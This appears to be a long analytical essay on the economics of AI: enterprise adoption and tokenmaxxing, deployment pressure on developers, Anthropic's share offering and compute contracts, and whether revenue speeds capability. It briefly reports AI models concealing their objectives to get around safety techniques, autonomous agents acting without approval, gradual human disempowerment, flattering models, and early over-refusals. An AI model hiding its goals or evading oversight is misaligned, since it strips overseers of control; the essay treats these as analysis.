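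Meta's reach probably explains why so many people tried Muse so quickly. It doesn't explain as well why 2.5 million people use it every day, or why they shopped so much in the first week that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits. But the shoppers may have been buying things they would otherwise have bought on a website, and nobody knows how many would pay for Muse. Meta could measure the effect of its reach by inviting a random sample of Instagram users to try Muse and comparing them, a few months later, with users who weren't invited.

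### Usage targets at work

In early 2026, many technology companies treated heavy token use as a sign of productivity, and employees competed to use as many tokens as they could, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. *Tokenmaxxing*, from Generative AI for Curious People, describes how the software company Salesforce set minimum spending targets for its engineers and showed them their usage on a desktop display that updated every 15 minutes.

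A Meta employee independently built a leaderboard that gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that total usage exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At Munis's rate of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $300 million. The real bill was probably much lower, because agents mostly reread stored text, for which Anthropic charges a tenth as much. If nine-tenths of the tokens were stored text, the bill would have been about $57 million. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

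There was a reasonable argument for pushing staff to use AI. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes tokenmaxxing as a way for a company to have its staff search for valuable new uses. DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, accepts that a leaderboard can get hesitant programmers to try the tools, though it advises against maximising use for its own sake. If they are right, pushing can help companies discover uses sooner, including ones nobody had asked for.

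But a target for token use gives people a reason to use tokens even when they have nothing useful to do with them. Staff at Meta and Amazon set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the rankings, and an Amazon executive, Dave Treadwell, told employees, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to Fortune (2026). One Amazon employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained about the employee's low AI use. Amazon closed its leaderboard, saying the leaderboard had achieved its purpose.

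Companies' AI bills also grew. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per tool, and that AT&T, Meta and Walmart also set limits. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month, partly because staff used an expensive model for everything, including emails. The resulting article, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026), also reports that tokenmaxxing had increased revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI.

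We can't tell from these anecdotes how much of the use was waste. The best measurement comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search its internal documents. After a month only 14.8% had tried it. The company then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for repeated ones. By the end of June 59.1% had tried the assistant, but the other two-fifths still had not, despite the threat of fines.

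The researchers could read the queries, and found that while the target was 200, 31% were either exact repeats or unrelated to work. The true share of filler may be higher, since pointless questions that employees reworded would not have counted as repeats. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% of monthly totals were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Use was low until the middle of the month and surged before the deadline.

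In July headquarters halved the target, but its memo was ambiguous, so 19 branches switched at once while 15 kept enforcing the old target until December. Gong and colleagues compared employees in branches that had switched with employees in branches that had not yet switched, controlling for fixed differences between people and for company-wide changes.

| Effect of halving the target | Change per employee per month |
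|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work queries | −2.7 |

Filler therefore made up about 90% of the fall. The effect on useful queries is imprecisely estimated and could be anything from a loss of about 12 a month to a gain of about six. Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff, the only employees whose output the researchers could observe, perhaps because the staff spent less time filling the quota. That result comes from only eight branches.

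The company never abolished its target, so we don't know how many people would have kept using the assistant without one. One hint is that some people found it worth using well beyond what the company required. Only 5% of active users exceeded the old target by more than 10%, but 25% exceeded the new one by that much.

Tokenmaxxing probably inflated growth in the spring of 2026, but it can't account for most of the demand. If most business use of AI that year had been filler, total use should have fallen once companies set limits. Instead, Ramp's customers kept using more tokens into September, and Anthropic's revenue kept rising.

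### How many people and firms use AI

Three surveys give what look like conflicting pictures of adoption, mainly because they count different things.

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks and counts each firm once, so a plumber with two employees counts as much as Walmart. Weighting firms by employment can give a much higher figure. In an older study cited in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 18% of workers.

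Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees surveyed used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily. The 53% includes people who asked a chatbot to shorten four emails all year, and a daily user may ask only one question each morning. Some people also use AI without realising it, when it is built into a program they already had.

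In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's global survey of companies, 37% reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. A company can benefit from AI without seeing higher profits, for instance if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers, or if staff finish early without telling their employer. Few companies can separate the effect of AI from other changes that year, so the answers are partly guesses. Still, the share has stopped rising while models have improved so much, which is evidence that better capability doesn't automatically become business value.

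### Why firms leave capability unused

People often call unused capability an overhang. In Cherny's "product overhang", nobody had built a suitable product, but firms also leave AI unused when products that work well are already on sale.

One reason is that a firm may have to pay a large fixed cost to fit AI to its own work. The Brookings article calls this the last mile problem and illustrates it with a bakery. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. A bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year, could therefore save

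5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

by having a camera and a computer do the checking. If the system cost $100,000 a year whatever the bakery's size, the owner would need about 35 bakers to break even, so an industrial bakery might buy one and a village bakery would not.

The researchers made this comparison for 414 visual tasks, using American wages from 2022. About 80% of the tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23% of the work, weighted by pay, was worth automating at what automation cost then. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If suppliers instead sold one system to a whole industry and competition kept prices down, the share worth automating would rise to as much as 88%.

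Those estimates assumed that each firm would have to gather examples and train a system for its own task, but a baker can now photograph a bag of flour and ask a general model about it for less than a cent. General models are close to the shared systems that the researchers expected to spread automation widely, so slow adoption in 2026 must have other causes as well. One is the cost of connecting a model to a firm's records and deciding what it may do with them. In the bakery, the model would also save little work, because someone must still take the photograph and the baker can already see the flour.

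Reliability matters because someone has to check the work. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes to write, and an AI system produces an acceptable one four times out of five. If she can check a report in 20 minutes, and writes it herself when the system fails, a report takes her 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes on average. If checking takes 50 minutes, because she has to trace every figure to its source, the average is 62 minutes and she is better off without AI. A model can become much better at writing reports and still go unused until its reports are easier to check.

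A firm that uses an AI system may also be liable for the system's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline owed only about 800 Canadian dollars, but a hospital or a bank could owe far more for an AI system's mistake.

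### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made these obstacles part of a general argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products by individuals and firms, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that let a technology spread through an economy. Methods can improve within months, but adoption and reorganisation may take decades because they depend on how fast people and institutions change.

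Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work, and retrained workers, which took about 40 years. On reliability, they cite a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor had usually suspected an infection.

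Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into the number of users. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI was already spreading quickly in fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution, because doctors, lawyers and officials had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. Workers can open a chatbot in a web browser, so using one doesn't require new facilities. Alexander and the group also expected that sufficiently capable AI would do much of the work of adoption itself, and that AI companies could use it to speed up their own research even if nobody else adopted it.

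The evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. Programmers took up agents within months, much faster than factories adopted electric motors. But programming suits agents unusually well, because the work is already digital and a program can often be tested at once. In most other work, Gallup's 16% and McKinsey's flat 37% look more like the slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor described. We can't tell from either survey whether future agents will be able to handle integration and checking themselves. If they can, adoption might speed up suddenly after years of slow growth.

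### Refusal

Some institutions refuse a product even though it is available to them and they know what it does. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

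Students were among ChatGPT's most enthusiastic early users, but the districts banned it because students and the adults responsible for them can want different things. A twelve-year-old, for example, wants to finish the essay that her school assigned to teach her to write. Bans can be hard to sustain, however. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision that May. School rules also have little effect on what students do at home.

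Public opinion is also unfavourable. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. People can think AI is developing too fast and still use it, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans are unwilling to use AI. Gallup found that 53% of workers use AI at work. If its workers and the poll's adults were the same people, at least 17% of them would both use AI at work and think it is developing too fast, since 53% and 64% add up to 117%.

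People can sensibly use a product and still wish it had spread more slowly, or not at all. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this with social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, the students they studied wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for a month while their classmates kept it, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. An employee who uses AI because her colleagues do, and who would fall behind if she stopped, may be in a similar position. Her use adds to demand, and a developer can't tell her apart from a delighted user in its records.

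### Heavy and light users

Total use can grow fast while most people hardly use AI, because a few use so much. Meta's leaderboard is an extreme case. The company's 60 trillion tokens over the 30 days average about 700 million for each of its roughly 85,000 employees, but the top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. The gap is smaller in ordinary offices but still large. OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025) found that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many coding messages.

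We can use Gallup's shares to see how such gaps affect total use. Of every 100 employees, on average, 16 use AI daily, 37 use it occasionally, and 47 rarely or never use it. Suppose each daily user gives it 100 jobs a month and each occasional user gives it four. The daily users then account for 1,600 of the 1,748 jobs, or 92%. If they double their use and nobody else changes, the total almost doubles, but Gallup's shares stay the same.

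Low adoption in surveys is compatible with strong demand from people who have found a use for AI, but it is evidence against the idea that each new capability attracts customers across the whole economy. Light users may also hold back for different reasons, which affect whether their use will grow. A nurse whose hospital forbids AI might become a heavy user soon after the rule changes. A roofer who uses it twice a year to word a difficult letter may have no more work for it, however capable it becomes.

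## How demand becomes pressure to deploy

Deployment pressure is what a developer expects to lose by delaying a model's release. Total demand is a poor measure of it, since most customers will keep paying whether the model comes out this week or next. Demand usually adds to the pressure, though some kinds of demand give a developer reasons to wait.

### The cost of one more week

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could spend another week testing it. It should wait if

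expected harm avoided > revenue lost + customers lost for good + fixed costs that run on.

The expected harm avoided is the reduction in the probability of a failure from a week's testing, multiplied by the damage the failure would do. The revenue lost is what the new model would have added to that week's sales. Some customers may also leave for a rival during the week and never return, which costs the developer whatever they would have spent in later years. The only fixed costs to count are those the delay adds, such as another week's rent for computers hired for the launch.

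*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million for July to September 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a new model by a week would cost Anthropic much less than that, because its existing models would stay on sale. Much of a new model's use can come from customers switching from its predecessor, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For example, if customers would spend $500 million on a new model in a week, but would spend $370 million of that on older models if it were delayed, the delay would lose Anthropic $130 million in revenue.

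The table uses that figure, which is 10% of weekly revenue. It also assumes that the delay adds $20 million in bills and drives away customers who spend $67 million a year (0.1% of the total) and would have stayed for two years. Anthropic has published none of these three numbers, so they are illustrative.

| | Cost of a week's delay | Cost if demand for the new model doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $130 million | $260 million |
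| Customers lost for good | $134 million | $268 million |
| Fixed costs that run on | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $284 million | $548 million |

Testing tends to find the most serious faults early. Suppose the first extra week of testing would cut expected harm by $800 million, the second by $400 million and the third by $200 million. If each week of delay costs $284 million, the developer should test for two extra weeks. If demand doubles, the cost of delay doubles too, and the developer should test for only one.

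However, demand can also increase the harm a model does. If twice as many people use the model, twice as many may get bad medical advice, so each week of testing prevents twice as much harm and the developer should still test for two weeks. Demand shortens testing mainly when the danger doesn't depend on the number of ordinary customers, as when a single attacker could use the model to build a weapon.

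The decision also depends on whose harm the developer counts. Suppose a failure would do $500 billion of damage to the world, of which the developer would bear $20 billion through lawsuits and lost business. If the developer counts only its own losses, it should wait a week if the extra testing cuts the probability of failure by at least 1.4 percentage points. If it counts everyone's losses, a cut of 0.06 points is enough. The second calculation is rough, because customers lose something by waiting and rivals gain some of the sales the developer loses. Still, for a wide range of risk reductions, waiting would be good for the world but bad for the company.

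The gap is even wider for the largest risks, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. Anthropic's share offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If Anthropic caused a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would therefore bear at most 15% of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and the usual remedy is to make companies carry insurance. But in its filing for the offering, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

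Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because the law requires a prospectus to tell investors what could hurt their investment. But the complaint does show that a purely commercial calculation would include only the harms that also hurt the company.

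### Forecasts and computing contracts

Developers decide when to release a model before they know what it will earn, so demand first affects the decision through a forecast. A forecast of fast growth can make even a short delay look very expensive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew about 47% that quarter, after 144% in the previous one. Suppose Anthropic's planners expected revenue to keep growing 47% a quarter for another year, and believed that releasing a model a week late would push all of that growth back by a week. Without the delay, weekly revenue would climb from $1.3 billion to $6 billion over the year. The delay would cost the difference, $4.7 billion, which is more than sixteen times the figure in the table.

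A single release rarely has that much influence, and Anthropic told investors that it expects growth to slow. But falling behind can be expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slower third quarter largely to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, though he also mentions data retention problems and claims that people use less AI in the summer. Every ten percentage points of growth that quarter were worth about $1.2 billion. If poor models reduced growth by even ten points, Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to release a better one quickly. It also has a reason to make sure the next model is good, which can take longer.

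When an AI company signs a computing contract, its forecast of demand becomes an obligation to pay. By 2 November Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The commitments run to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after the end of September. That is about $1.4 billion a week, slightly more than Anthropic was taking in.

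Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little customers use its services. Kahn reports that businesses paying by use brought in about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year, and that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, signed contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue, which would cover only 15% of the payments due in the year from September. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

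Anthropic owes the $1.4 billion whether or not it delays a launch by a week, so that money isn't a cost of the delay. The contracts still make waiting more expensive. A company that rented computers by the hour could save money by serving fewer customers, but one that has already committed to pay for them saves very little, so nearly all the revenue it loses is lost profit. It can recover some of the value by using the idle computers for research or for the extra tests.

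Anthropic also isn't short of cash. Nolan puts its liquidity at $146.6 billion at the end of September, before the share offering, which is about twice what it owes over the following year. Anthropic could afford to delay a model for a month, but not to go several years without sales growth. It expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months, and at the third quarter's rate it was earning $68 billion a year. The contracts therefore put more pressure on Anthropic to keep releasing better models over several years than to release any one of them on a particular date.

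Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is weaker evidence of pressure than it looks. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long-term contracts, and on $2 billion of noncash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The $23.3 billion net loss came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value.

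Expensive computing can also delay deployment, because a company with no spare chips can't serve a new model however much people want it. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI postponed giving free users its new image generator because paying customers had used it so heavily.

### Customers who have built on a model

Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to 30 September, and about 250 brought more than $10 million. Customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Many of them probably run software that depends on Claude.

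These customers make it easier to delay a new model. A firm that has spent months fitting Claude into its insurance software is unlikely to rebuild it just because the next version is a week late. But their dependence also makes it harder to withdraw a model already in use.

Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Investors like these contracts because they make revenue more predictable, and they could help safety for the same reason. A customer who has promised to pay until 2029 can't leave if a new model is released a month late. The contracts would help less if they also promised particular models by particular dates.

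Large customers can influence a developer in ways that don't show up in total sales. A bank that spends $20 million a year can ask its account manager when the next model will arrive, and the manager may repeat the question at a planning meeting. A student paying $20 a month has no account manager. The requests that reach the people who decide when to release a model may therefore come from a few hundred companies, whose needs differ from those of most users.

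### Investors before a share offering

A company about to sell shares has an unusually strong reason to avoid bad news. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). If announcing a model delay had lowered the price by 1%, the company would have received $794 million less for the same shares, nearly three times the cost of a week's delay in the example above. Nobody has shown that the offering changed the date of any release, but a developer would have good reason to finish a launch before such a sale, or to wait until afterwards to disclose a problem.

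The law discourages a company from hiding a serious problem from people buying its shares, because it may have to compensate them later. An offering can therefore bring out information about safety. According to Rijo, Anthropic amended its week-old filing to add that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI.

After an offering, shareholders can sue, sell their shares or, in most companies, vote out the directors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a listing would probably force Anthropic to choose between putting shareholders' interests first and giving some shares extra votes. Anthropic chose special classes of shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the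 votes on other matters. Anthropic also remains a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

Outside investors therefore can't remove the board for delaying a model. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder for the company to raise money and keep employees paid partly in stock. Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's public-benefit duties. The shares were priced above the expected range, so any discount was too small to prevent a successful sale. That could mean investors accept that Anthropic may sometimes put safety before profit, or that they don't expect it to do so often.

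Mowshowitz leans towards the second explanation. He thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and won't slow down alone. In his reading, it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take stronger measures only if the whole industry did. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for ordinary good governance than for AI safety. Companies have reason to sound ordinary when selling shares and cautious when talking to regulators, so the filing is only modest evidence of what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model.

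OpenAI's plans for a share offering are harder to compare because its draft filing is confidential, so outsiders can't read its warnings about safety or commercial pressure. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI submitted the draft to the regulator in June and had not decided on timing. In an earlier document, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

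On paper, that agreement is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, because it requires directors to ignore lost revenue when they decide a safety question. But somebody has to decide which questions are about safety. If the safety team wants another week of tests and the sales team wants to launch on Monday, the company could treat the launch date as a safety question or as an ordinary business decision.

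### What customers ask for

Customers can press for things other than an earlier release, and some of these requests affect safety without moving any date.

Customers may also want models to have more autonomy. An engineer who must approve every command can't leave an agent working overnight, so she may want to turn off the approval requests. Claude Code has had a setting that does this, with the word "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic warned investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A developer might spend an extra month testing a model and then give it wide permissions because customers insist, so a later release date doesn't show that the developer resisted the pressure.

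Many customers also want fewer refusals, often with good reason. Early versions of Claude turned down harmless requests, and when Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024, it advertised that the new models did so less often. A model that will explain how to kill a stuck computer process is more useful than one that refuses, and no more dangerous. The decision is harder when a customer wants help with something the developer considers harmful.

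The American government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is fighting in court. A developer can therefore turn down a very large customer, but doing so can also hurt its business with others. Anthropic warned that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection.

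Some customers want a developer to keep an old model available. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI soon brought it back for subscribers. Businesses may want to keep an old model because a new one may respond differently to instructions they spent months perfecting. This demand slows the switch to new models. If the old model has a known fault, such as a tendency to flatter people who are unwell, the delay prolongs the harm, even though it can look like caution.

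### Demand for safety

Customers also want AI that works and doesn't leak their data, which can make a developer more careful. A hospital may ask for security audits before it signs a contract, and a bank may test a model for months before it lets staff use it. An extra week of testing can be part of what these buyers pay for.

Customers can leave on easy terms, which makes Anthropic's revenue uncertain and its mistakes expensive. If a serious security failure reduced sales by 5% for one quarter, Anthropic would lose about $850 million, as much as it would lose from a three-week delay in the example. A company that expects customers to react this strongly has a commercial reason to test for longer.

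Buyers mostly look for faults that would hurt them. An insurer will notice if a model miscalculates claims, but it has much less reason to check whether the model would help a stranger design a weapon, because it would bear little of the harm. Other faults are hard for anyone to detect. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions may decline. If the developer can't measure this reliably, its customers are unlikely to do better.

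Lawsuits can make a developer pay for some of the harm that buyers ignore. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged, among other things, that the company had cut safety testing short to launch GPT-4o ahead of a Google event. If courts accept such arguments, a rushed schedule becomes evidence against the developer, and rejecting a request for another week of tests becomes a legal risk.

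Legal settlements can be large enough to affect whether a delay is worthwhile. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The case did not involve a hasty release, but the settlement was larger than a week of Anthropic's revenue a year later. In the example, a week's delay would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $1.5 billion settlement by 19 percentage points. A week of testing will seldom reduce the risk that much, though it might if the testers already suspected a particular fault.

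Courts work best when it is clear who was harmed, how, and by which product. They work badly when thousands of people each suffer a small loss, or when nobody can tell which company's model an attacker used. So customers and courts give developers good reasons to prevent visible failures, but much weaker reasons to prevent rare catastrophes.

### Firms that adopt because others do

Waiting is also costly for the companies that buy AI, and that cost can push them to adopt a system they would rather nobody had. For example, two accounting firms might each make a profit of $10 million a year. Either could give much of its work to AI agents and use the savings to cut its prices. The table shows one firm's profit before it pays for the AI.

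| | Its rival doesn't adopt | Its rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| The firm doesn't adopt | $10 million | $7 million |
| The firm adopts | $12 million | $9 million |

Adopting is worth $2 million to each firm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt, and each ends up with $9 million because competition has passed the savings on to clients. A developer could charge each firm nearly $2 million for a system that leaves both worse off than they were without it. The clients may gain more than the firms lose, so the system could still benefit society, but we can't tell from the developer's sales how large that benefit is.

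This kind of competition also increases the pressure on developers. A firm that fears its rival will get a better model first has a reason to switch suppliers as soon as one appears. Developers therefore expect to lose more customers for good, even if the new model would add little to what those customers can do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that pressures of this kind could eventually lead humanity to lose control of its future, even if no AI system rebels and no developer is careless. On the paper's account, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. Anyone who holds back from using AI falls behind those who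 don't. These effects reinforce one another, as when companies that have grown rich through automation lobby for laws that favour more of it.

One objection is that competition has forced firms to adopt machines for two centuries, and most people became richer. Farmers bought tractors because their neighbours did, and the labourers they no longer needed found work in factories and offices. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this worked because there were always jobs that machines couldn't do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will also be able to do the new jobs, and more cheaply than people. People keep some of their bargaining power if some valuable work still needs humans, for example because customers want a human teacher or nurse.

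Slow adoption is another reason for doubt. Only a quarter of American businesses used AI in late 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every firm must adopt it or fail. A plumber who is already fully booked, for example, has little to fear from a competitor's chatbot. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process. Although slow adoption gives people more time to respond, it doesn't guarantee that they will.

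If AI systems do what their owners want, then people still own the companies and vote for the governments, and could tell both to change course. The paper argues that an owner who orders her company to slow down will lose business to owners who don't. This is a good argument against relying on individual restraint, but a weaker one against laws that bind all competitors. A factory owner who stopped employing children in 1830 gave his rivals an advantage, and child labour laws removed that advantage by applying to everyone. Voters could limit the use of AI in the same way, provided they act while governments still depend on them and companies can't move to a country without the limits.

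## Whether revenue from deployment speeds the next capability

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent part of it on building better models. The loop gain measures how far such spending leads to further sales and further models. It is the product of four responses:

loop gain = demand response × revenue response × spending response × capability response

Each response is an elasticity. The table gives two examples with invented numbers.

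| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Demand response: extra demand from 1% more capability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Revenue response: extra revenue from 1% more demand | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Spending response: extra research spending from 1% more revenue | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Capability response: extra capability from 1% more research spending | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loop gain | 0.3 | 1.08 |

Suppose a researcher's discovery raises capability by 1%. In example A, the resulting sales pay for another 0.3%, then 0.09%, and so on, and the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43%. In example B, the discovery leads to another 1.08%, then 1.17%, and the ninth round adds about 2%.

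Doubling any one response doubles the gain, so the most important response is the one with the widest plausible range of values. In these examples, that is the spending response. Example A's gain would rise from 0.3 to 0.72 if it had example B's spending response, but only to 0.4 if it had example B's demand response. The true spending response could be close to zero if investors would have paid for the same research without any sales, or well above one if good sales lead investors to add money of their own.

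### A rough estimate

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also multiply elasticities around a loop, but they then add the gains from several loops, including one in which AI systems help with AI research. In their model, progress accelerates without outside help if the sum exceeds one, so the revenue loop can push the sum above one even if its own gain is below one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also combine technological and economic loops, and ask whether the loops together overcome the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

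Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the AI research loop, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. But their figures allow a rough estimate for revenue. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model is associated with about 15 more points, so one more point takes about 17% more computing. If spending on computing grows at the same rate as revenue, the loop reaches a gain of one when each extra point brings in 17% more revenue.

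Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If that took 16 months, they gained 12 points a year. AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. At 12 points a year, that is growth of about 10% per point, which implies a loop gain of 0.6. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, or about 24% per point at the same pace, which implies a loop gain of 1.4.

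Both estimates are probably too high because they treat all revenue growth as the result of greater capability. Lower prices, new products and firms' late adoption of older models also raised revenue. Another problem with Anthropic's figure is that some of its new customers came from rivals. Revenue from those customers can pay for Anthropic's research, but it takes money away from research elsewhere, so one company can have a gain above one while the industry's is below one.

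Revenue also grows more slowly than use. Business customers' spending on tokens levelled off for a while in 2026 even as their use kept rising, and many consumers pay nothing. Meta told investors in October that its agent Muse was "very compute-intensive to run" and would become profitable once costs had fallen more than tenfold and revenue had reached scale. Until then, each new Muse user adds to demand but loses Meta money.

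The 17% figure for the capability response comes from comparing models that used different amounts of computing. The models that used more also tended to be newer and to benefit from better methods, so extra computing alone may improve capability less than the comparison suggests. Final training runs also account for only a small part of research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Experiments may lead to better methods, which the calculation leaves out, so on this point it could be too high or too low.

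### Capital spending ahead of revenue

The estimate also assumed that research spending keeps pace with revenue. In 2026 the largest technology companies spent far more on AI than they earned from it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent a combined total of more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January the four planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they expected to spend $720–740 billion.

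Nobody can add up the matching revenue exactly, because companies define AI revenue differently and some of it is counted twice. When a firm pays Anthropic for Claude and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, Anthropic and Amazon both record a sale. Microsoft's AI business passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion in early 2026, up 123% in a year, according to The Slop's *650 billion big tech ai spending spree divides markets*. Microsoft expected to make about $170 billion in capital investments that calendar year.

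Comparing those two numbers directly makes the position look worse than it is, since the equipment will earn money for several years. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest to data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the same split holds for all four companies and the buildings last 20 years, the AI assets they bought in 2026 would cost about $69 billion a year to replace as they wear out. This assumes that three-quarters of the spending is for AI, as IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated for a slightly larger group. If better chips make the servers obsolete after three years, the cost rises to $128 billion a year.

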